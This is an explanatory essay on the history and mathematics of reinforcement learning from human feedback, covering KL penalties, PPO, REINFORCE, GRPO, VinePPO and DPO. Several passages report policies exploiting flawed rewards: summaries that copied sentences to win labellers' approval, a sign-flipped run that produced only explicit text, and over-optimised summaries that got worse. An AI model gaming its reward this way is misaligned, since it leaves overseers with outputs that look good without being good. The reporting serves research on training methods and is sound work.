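If the reward model scores the answer at 1.5, the total is 1.27. The word "smiled" accounts for nine tenths of the penalty, because training has made it eight times as likely. If the reference policy had given it a probability of 0.0001, the penalty for that word alone would have been 0.83. A token that training has made less likely adds a small bonus instead, but the average penalty over the policy's own answers is never negative.

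Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single answer, much as the bonus for spread-out actions did in 2017, and keeps the text within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style experiments, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!".

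They also state which policy would be best under this objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, the first scoring 0 and the second scoring 1. The reference policy writes the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy writes the second answer 45 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes the second answer almost every time.

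Different runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes drifted by very different amounts. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training with a proportional controller, a standard tool of control engineering that makes a correction in proportion to the error:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\frac{\text{current KL}-\text{target KL}}{\text{target KL}}$$

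The error $e$ is clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. The happiness experiment used a target of 10 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. At 11 nats the controller raises $\beta$ by 1 per cent, and at 15 nats it raises $\beta$ by 2 per cent, the maximum that the limit on $e$ allows.

### Summaries that copied whole sentences

The same researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. They collected up to 60,000 choices for each task while the policy was training. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the articles.

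However, the policy had learned mainly to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. It copied selectively, skipping openings such as "hello", but the original model rarely copied those either. A program that returned the first three sentences beat the policy on 55 per cent of the posts and 60 per cent of the articles.

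One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries for each task and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Accuracy does not explain why labellers also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers had judged something other than the intended quality. Copying is quick to check for, so labellers who judged summaries by it could work fast.

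Labelling during training had made this harder to catch. By the time the quality checks identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. But collecting all the labels before training gave worse results. With 60,000 labels each, the policy trained with continued labelling beat the one trained only on labels collected beforehand on 64 per cent of posts and 65 per cent of articles. Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied a lot between runs. Their 60,000-label Reddit policy, for instance, beat the 30,000-label one on only 40 per cent of posts.

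### A reversed sign

During one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the text that labellers liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because the KL penalty would have become a reward for departing from natural language. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the policy kept writing fluently. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt.

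In the robot and game experiments, continued labelling had let people correct bad behaviour, but here correct labels pushed the policy further in the wrong direction. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop an assembly line.

### Better summaries from trained labellers

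Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They put much more work into the labelling. During paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. In total, they made 64,832 comparisons.

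Each policy started as a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries after reinforcement learning to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate. The larger policy did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. With length held equal, labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less than without the adjustment.

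With $\beta=0.05$, the larger policy ended training 14 nats from its starting point, so the penalty lowered its reward by 0.7 points on average. Two summaries differ by that much when people choose the better one 67 per cent of the time. A typical summary was about a million times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, a factor of about 1.3 per token for a summary near the task's 48-token limit. Researchers later found that the penalty can fail over long runs.

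The reward model sometimes relied on superficial features of a summary. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people. Stiennon and colleagues also added the question "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories instead of asking for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, but the larger one usually did not. Policies trained too heavily to raise an earlier reward model's score wrote worse summaries.

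ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs of summaries from the imitation model, but on only about 50 per cent of pairs from the trained policy, which is no better than guessing. The learned reward still agreed with them on 62 per cent of pairs from the trained policy, but it was expensive because labelling took thousands of hours.

### InstructGPT

Users of a general language model may ask for many things besides summaries, such as a poem, a translation or an explanation of code. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to handle such requests. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 40 contractors did the labelling.

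The contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, which gave about 13,000 training examples. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers from the models, so each ranking contained between six and 36 comparisons. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt at once. They then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without labels, using the reward model's score for each complete answer and the KL penalty at each token.

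Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, the InstructGPT models' output included invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

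At first, this training also made the models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues largely repaired the damage by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[R(x,y)\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is text from GPT-3's original training data, and $c$ determines how much it counts. The policy now had to keep predicting ordinary text well while it learned to earn higher reward. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests, so staying near the reference policy did not guarantee that the model kept its abilities.

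InstructGPT had other faults, such as offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody can predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

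### What stayed the same and what changed

The table sets the method of Christiano and colleagues beside its versions for text.

| Part of the method | Robots and games (2017) | Text (2019–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Comparison of two clips | Choice among two or four texts, or a ranking of four to nine |
| Object of the judgement | One or two seconds of behaviour | A whole answer |
| Reward model | Three networks trained from scratch | One network that starts as a language model |
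| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained language model |
| Learning algorithm | Policy gradient | Policy gradient |
| Limit on drift | None from the starting policy | KL penalty |
| Time of labelling | Throughout training | Throughout training or before it in 2019, mainly in batches from 2020 |

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for marks from 1 to 10. They switched to comparisons because two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and because labellers adjusted their marks as the policy changed. Knox and Stone had suspected TAMER's trainers of doing the same a decade earlier. Each comparison included more than two options, which saved time because the labeller had to read the prompt only once.

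The reward model also draws on work outside control. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to "learning to rank", which others had used to order search results. A reward model for text has to understand language, so researchers start with a language model and replace the part that predicts tokens with one that gives a score. The policy starts as a language model too, because Ziegler and colleagues wanted to build on recent successes in which pretrained models needed only a little further training for a new task.

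People judge whole answers because a fragment doesn't show whether an answer is good. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. A labeller cannot apply this definition to five words from the middle of a summary, whereas one second of running is enough to show whether a robot runs well.

All three papers used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action. PPO also trains a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished answer. In 2019 the value function shared a network with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave each its own network, because updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Researchers later proposed simpler replacements for PPO.

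Ziegler and colleagues chose to move to labelling in batches because labelling during training had caused problems. Since everything ran at once, an error in any part stopped the whole system, and it was hard to test one part alone. With batches, researchers can check the labels before using them. They then train a policy on a fixed reward model, collect comparisons of the policy's output, and repeat. This keeps some of the benefit of continued labelling, but nobody corrects the reward model while the policy is training on it.

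### Clear goals in control, vague goals in language

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that the main risk of training language models on preferences comes from this move from control to language. A control engineer can define success exactly, for instance as using the least energy over a run. In language, they argue, people's values are harder to compute or inherently vague, yet the optimisation methods are much the same. Control also assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, but people's preferences change over time. They argue from the history of the field, but the human evaluations in the three OpenAI papers offer a way to test their claim.

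The copied summaries of 2019 support them. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, and only the researchers' own reading suggested that the policy had not done better. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the researchers could see immediately from the game score that contractors' labels had misled the policy. Stiennon and colleagues solved the problem by training labellers until they agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. This made the researchers' judgement the standard for success, although the researchers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time when they had not discussed the examples first.

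For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers really cared about those two. They had also asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answer.

On the other hand, labellers agreed often enough for their comparisons to measure progress. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Within the original group, two people agreed on 73 per cent of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and people erred independently, each person would have been wrong about 16 per cent of the time. On this estimate,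 judging text was noisier than judging the Atari clips used by Ibarz and colleagues, but the labels were still useful.

But labellers may agree less often as the policy improves, whereas a game score is as exact for experts as for beginners. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed on 71 per cent of pairs of summaries from the larger imitation model, but on only 60 per cent of pairs from the policy trained from that model. The second figure is uncertain by about six points.

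Control tasks don't always have clear goals either. Christiano and colleagues judged their backflip by eye, and no formula could reliably predict which gait an exoskeleton's wearer would find comfortable. Clear goals also don't prevent every failure. Policies trained on frozen reward models collapsed in Atari games that had exact scores, much as Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse when a policy was optimized too far against the learned reward. The evaluations show that failures are harder to detect in language tasks, because researchers have no score to check against and have to ask more people, who may make the same mistakes as the original labellers. But the evaluations don't establish that the move to language is the main risk.

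## Text generation as a control problem with known dynamics (2022–2024)

The goals of language tasks are often vaguer than those of control tasks, but the dynamics of text are much simpler. If a language model has the text "The pole fell to the" and chooses the token "left", the next state is "The pole fell to the left". Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write the rule as

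$$s_{t+1}=s_t;[a_t],\qquad p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=1$$

where the semicolon means that the program appends the token to the text. In the formula for the probability of a trajectory, every factor for the dynamics is therefore 1. Two answers to the same prompt differ only because the policy drew different tokens.

The state also needs no additions like the cart-pole's velocities, because a language model generates each token only from the text so far.

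A program can also return to any point in an answer by giving the model the text up to that point and letting it continue. Such resets are rare in control. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the standard Gym software lets a program return only to the start of a run.

The table lists these and other differences, several of which come from Lambert.

| | Robot learning to walk | Language model writing one answer |
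|---|---|---|
| Next state | Follows from physics that the designer may not know and that may be partly random | The old text plus the new token |
| Return to an earlier state | Rarely possible outside a simulator | Possible at every token |
| Reward | Often at every step | Usually one score at the end |
| Discounting | Usual | Usually none |
| Starting policy | Usually random | A trained language model |
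| Available actions | A force at each joint | Tens of thousands of tokens, few of them likely |
| Start of the next run | A starting position | A new prompt from a dataset |

This description fits a single answer to a fixed prompt. When a model uses a search engine or waits for a person's reply, part of the next state comes from outside the model.

### One action or many

The token-level view treats each token as an action, while the bandit view treats the whole answer as a single action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that known dynamics make the bandit view possible. Since nothing unexpected can happen between the first token and the last, only the prompt and the finished answer matter.

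The two views are closer than they sound. The policy gradient for a whole answer multiplies its reward by $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Rewarding the answer as one action is therefore the same as giving every token in it the full reward. Suppose a model writes a good paragraph with one wrong date, and the paragraph scores below average. The update makes every token in the paragraph less likely, including the correct ones. The correct tokens regain probability only because they also appear in other answers that score well.

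The bandit view therefore does not identify which part of an answer led to its score. It also leaves out the answer's length, which affects how errors grow over a run. The token-level view can account for both, but it requires an estimate of how good an unfinished answer is, and raters have judged only finished ones.

OpenAI's early text models mixed the two views. Their reward models scored whole answers, while the learning algorithm estimated a value for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction in *From r to Q*, but it does no harm by itself, because a task with many steps can have a single reward at the end.

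### What PPO brought from control

That learning algorithm was PPO, which was designed for control. For each action, the program compares the value function's predictions of the reward still to come, $V$, before and after it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The action's advantage is a weighted sum of this difference and all later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

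This is *generalised advantage estimation*. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later differences count. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three steps, a correct answer earns 1, and $\gamma=1$. The value function estimates the model's chance of success at 40 per cent at the start and 90 per cent after the second step.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
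|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restates the problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Finds the right substitution | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Calculates the answer | 0.9 | Reward of 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With $\lambda=0$, the second step correctly gets most of the credit, but only because the predictions are accurate. If the value function had wrongly predicted 0.9 after the first step, restating the problem would have received the credit instead. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction before the step. A wrong prediction then does not distort the average update, but each estimate depends on how the rest of that one answer happened to turn out. A low $\lambda$ therefore risks *bias*, an error that more data cannot remove, while a high $\lambda$ adds *variance*, noise that averages out with more data.

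PPO's other main part is clipping. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the program collected the data, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.40. Raising the probability to 0.48 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit, so the update has no reason to go on. In control, a single large update can ruin a policy, which then collects bad data for the next one.

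These parts take up a lot of memory when training language models. PPO may keep four large models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, the value network for a model with 7 billion parameters took up 112 gigabytes during training.

### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether text needs any of this. Their alternative was REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992, which they applied to whole answers:

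$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The baseline $b$ is the average reward so far in training. They also tested a variant called RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"), which writes several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. RLOO therefore measures each prompt's difficulty without using a value network.

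The experiments used two models, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with 7 billion. The training data were Stiennon's comparisons of Reddit summaries and 112,000 dialogue comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For each combination of data and model, every reinforcement learning method used the same reward model.

In a preliminary experiment with Llama on the dialogue data, they set $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The more PPO relied on the value network's predictions, the lower the reward. Clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and training went no worse without it. With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or probability ratios, PPO becomes what they call a vanilla policy gradient, which still treats every token as an action and uses a value network as its baseline.

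GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then compared each method's output with the summary or reply in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it preferred the method's output.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
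| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Treating the whole answer as one action worked at least as well as treating each token as an action, and comparing answers to the same prompt helped more than using a value network. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the starting policy. A robot that starts by moving at random produces very noisy gradients, so PPO accepts some bias to reduce the noise. A trained language model already gives nearly all its probability to a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy and the bias brings no benefit.

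However, PPO's worst result is hard to interpret because its replies in the Llama dialogue test averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. The output was judged by GPT-4, which tends to prefer longer text, and not by people. Such short replies may also mean that PPO was badly tuned for this task. The smaller, ten-point gap on summaries is probably a better guide to how much the choice of method matters.

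Poor predictions from the value network could also explain the result for $\lambda$, since relying on them would have done harm even where there was a lot of noise to remove.

### Continuing from the middle of an answer

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value network was poor at predicting a model's chance of success in mathematical reasoning. They returned to each step of a model's solution, had the model finish the problem 256 times from there, and compared its success rate with the network's prediction. At best, the network came within 0.05 of the measured rate for 65 per cent of the steps. When it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training.

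The usual check had not revealed this, because the network explained between 70 and 90 per cent of the variance in rewards, which normally indicates a well-trained value function. It may have done so largely by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which is of little help in choosing the next step. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memory, whereas later steps vary too much.

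Their method, VinePPO, replaces the value network with the same procedure on a smaller scale. At each step of a solution, the model writes $K$ complete continuations, and the average of their rewards is the estimated value:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. Suppose $K=9$, and three of the continuations started before a certain step reach the right answer, compared with eight of those started after it. The estimates are 0.33 and 0.89, so all tokens in that step receive an advantage of 0.56. An estimate from nine samples is rough, with a typical error of 0.17 when the true chance is one half, but it is unbiased. The program uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train on them directly.

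The idea of branching off from intermediate states comes from control. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) described a "vine" version of its method that did this, but noted that it needs a system that can return to those states. This is always possible when generating text.

The experiments trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on competition problems and school arithmetic, and a program checked the final answers. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, RLOO and the other methods tested, and its lead was larger on the harder problems. Each training step took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But on the competition problems, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time with the small model, and in about a third of the steps and two thirds of the time with the large one.

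Since PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, the comparison is good evidence that per-step credit can help with text. It doesn't contradict Ahmadian and colleagues' main result, because the tasks differ. In one of VinePPO's examples, a single step determined whether the model would solve the problem, while a summary rarely depends on one decision. Both studies found that $\lambda=1$ worked best for ordinary PPO, as one would expect if its value networks were unreliable.

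### Value networks in long reasoning

The solutions in these experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long. Reasoning models now write many thousands of tokens before they answer. According to *VAPO* (2025), training them with ordinary PPO made their answers much shorter and their performance worse.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes the failure to two problems with the value network. The network starts untrained, so it misleads the policy in the first updates, and the reward fades on its way back through a long answer. With $\lambda=0.95$, the difference that contains the final reward has a weight of 0.6 per cent a hundred tokens earlier and practically zero a thousand tokens earlier. The paper's solution is to train the value network on the fixed starting policy first, then use $\lambda=1$ for the network's own training and 0.95 only for the policy's advantages.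 With these changes, PPO did significantly better on mathematics, programming and science questions. *VAPO* also adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that VAPO outperformed methods without a value network.

Meanwhile, most researchers had dropped the value network. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. Like RLOO, GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, but it subtracts the whole group's average score from each answer's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and every token in an answer receives that answer's number. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls methods without a value network "the practical default, not the only option".

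A technique from robotics may make value networks more useful. In simulation, researchers sometimes give the value network information that they withhold from the policy, such as the exact position of an object. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) applies this to text by giving the value network the correct answer, or the other answers in the group with their rewards. This does not distort the average update as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being judged. The policy never receives the information, so it can't learn to rely on it.

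In all four of their experiments, the informed value network led to better results than an ordinary one. It also beat the group average in the three experiments that included that method. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary value network would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a single move. When the network had to predict whether a program's input and output matched, the ordinary version did slightly worse than the group average. Each result comes from two or three runs with one 4-billion-parameter model.

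Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO on control and text under the same training objective, in more than 1,200 runs. Their explanation starts from the batch size $B$, the number of runs or answers behind each update. They approximate how well an update points in the right direction as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is lower for a more biased method, $\nu$ is higher for a noisier one, and a perfect update scores 1. Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$. With 16 answers, PPO scores 0.30 and GRPO 0.20. With 1,600 answers, PPO scores 0.78 and GRPO 0.89. The methods draw level at 433, because larger batches remove noise but leave the bias.

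The table shows their results for the version of PPO that relied least on the value network's predictions. In both control tasks, the program received the reward only at the end of a run, as in text generation.

| Task | Longest run | Result as batches grew |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 steps | GRPO ahead at every batch size, from 4 up |
| Pendulum | 200 steps | Level at 65,536 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 16 |
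| Half-Cheetah | 200 steps | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 tokens | Level from 256 |
| Computer tasks in a terminal | 65,536 tokens | Level at 2,048 |

In control, longer runs made the value network more useful, as expected if each extra step adds noise. A mathematical answer can be twenty times as long as the longest Half-Cheetah run, yet GRPO needed only 256 answers per update to catch up. This fits the explanation that a trained starting policy keeps the noise low. But the text experiments also used a different optimiser and other settings, so Wei and colleagues did not isolate that cause. The terminal result also comes from only one training run per setting. For control, *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group averages generally cannot replace a value network.

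These studies of reasoning rewarded correct final answers instead of learning a reward from human comparisons. They show how to optimise a reward given at the end of a long text, but a learned reward contains errors that a more effective algorithm could exploit.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Even REINFORCE needs a reward model, and the policy has to write new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. Their method, DPO, begins with the usual objective of a high reward minus a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had already stated the policy that maximises it. With the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is

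$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why this is the best policy, use the formula to replace the reward in the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective for prompt $x$ becomes

$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ gives the highest value.

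Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore the best one for some reward, and $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals that reward up to an additive constant for each prompt. In the earlier case, two answers have scores of 0 and 1, and the reference policy writes them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy writes them 55 and 45 per cent of the time. The log-ratios, times $\beta$, are −0.25 and 0.75. Adding $\beta\ln Z$, which is 0.25, to each gives the original scores of 0 and 1.

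The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. If both answers belong to the same prompt, $\beta\ln Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ then depends only on the two policies, and the loss on a recorded choice is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

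where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the scores. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. As in training a reward model, each pair counts in proportion to how wrong the current policy is about it. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. In a later test by Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO scored 66.6 on summaries and 39.0 and 61.9 on dialogue, below both versions of RLOO each time. Neither DPO nor training a separate reward model is better in principle. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a problem with three possible answers in which DPO never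 leaves the reference policy while a separate reward model leads to a better one, and another problem in which DPO does better.

DPO can also make preferred answers less likely during training, because its loss depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is expected when the reference policy has first been trained to imitate the preferred answers. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy equals minus a KL divergence, so it must fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference.

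### Where the two runs have to start and end

Suppose that people compare answers to two different prompts, where every answer to the first prompt scores 1 and every answer to the second scores 0. No answer is better than any other answer to the same prompt, so the best policy is the reference policy and all log-ratios are zero. But people prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time, and DPO can fit this preference only by changing the policy. It makes the first answer more likely than equally good alternatives only because that answer appeared in the data. A separate reward model could instead score the two prompts differently.

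The 2017 robot and game experiments compared clips with different starts, so the same problem would arise there. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows precisely what goes wrong by deriving DPO one token at a time. Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the value of a state under the best policy, counting the KL penalty. In a deterministic system,

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^{*}(s_{t+1})-V^{*}(s_t)$$

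The right-hand side is the advantage of the action. When the program adds these up over a run, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^{*}(s_0)-V^{*}(s_T)$$

No reward remains after an answer is finished, so $V^{*}(s_T)=0$. If both answers also start from the same prompt, $V^{*}(s_0)$ cancels and DPO's loss follows. A one-second clip of a walking robot meets neither condition, because it starts in an arbitrary state and ends while the robot can still earn reward.

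The derivation also gives DPO's log-ratios a meaning for single tokens, although people judged only whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model's log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens containing these errors. This single chosen example, with a few more in an appendix, suggests that DPO can assign credit within an answer but doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

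### A gamble that DPO gets wrong

The sum also depends on deterministic dynamics. If chance helps to decide the next state, the best policy can take into account only the average value of the possible next states. The intermediate values then no longer cancel, and the reward of a finished run contains another term:

$$\sum_t\Big(V^{*}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

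Each term in this sum is the luck in one step, which is the difference between the value of the state the system reached and the action's average value. DPO cannot represent this luck because its log-ratios contain only action probabilities. Zhang and Ying (2024) conclude in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that DPO's derivation does not carry over to such systems. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) extends DPO to longer runs, but this extension also relies on deterministic transitions.

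Consider a machine that can take a risky or a safe action. The risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and the safe one always pays 3. The risky action is better on average, since it pays 4. People compare the outcomes and choose between them as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They prefer 10 to 3 in 99.9 per cent of cases and 0 to 3 in 4.7 per cent, so the risky action wins

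$$0.4\times 0.999+0.6\times 0.047\approx 0.43$$

or 43 per cent of the comparisons. DPO sees only that people preferred the result of the risky action less than half the time. The gap in log-ratios, times $\beta$, that fits this best is $\ln(0.43/0.57)$, or about −0.29. If the reference policy takes both actions equally often and $\beta=0.5$, DPO lowers the probability of the risky action to 36 per cent. The average payment falls from 3.50 to 3.36, so training has made the machine worse. More comparisons would only confirm the 43 per cent.

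A reward model that scores outcomes avoids this mistake. It learns that the outcome worth 10 is 7 points better than the safe one and that the outcome worth 0 is 3 points worse. During reinforcement learning, the policy tries the risky action many times, and the scores average to $0.4\times 7-0.6\times 3=1$, the action's true advantage over the safe one. With the same $\beta$, the trained policy takes the risky action 88 per cent of the time and earns 3.88 on average.

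This works only if the reward model's input includes the outcome. If it scored only the action, it would learn the same gap of −0.29 as DPO. It also has to learn the size of the larger gap, and people would prefer an outcome worth 3 points to one worth 10 only about once in 1,100 comparisons. A few hundred comparisons may include no such case, and the model's estimate of the gap would then be a guess. The risky action still ranks first as long as that estimate is above 4.5 points.

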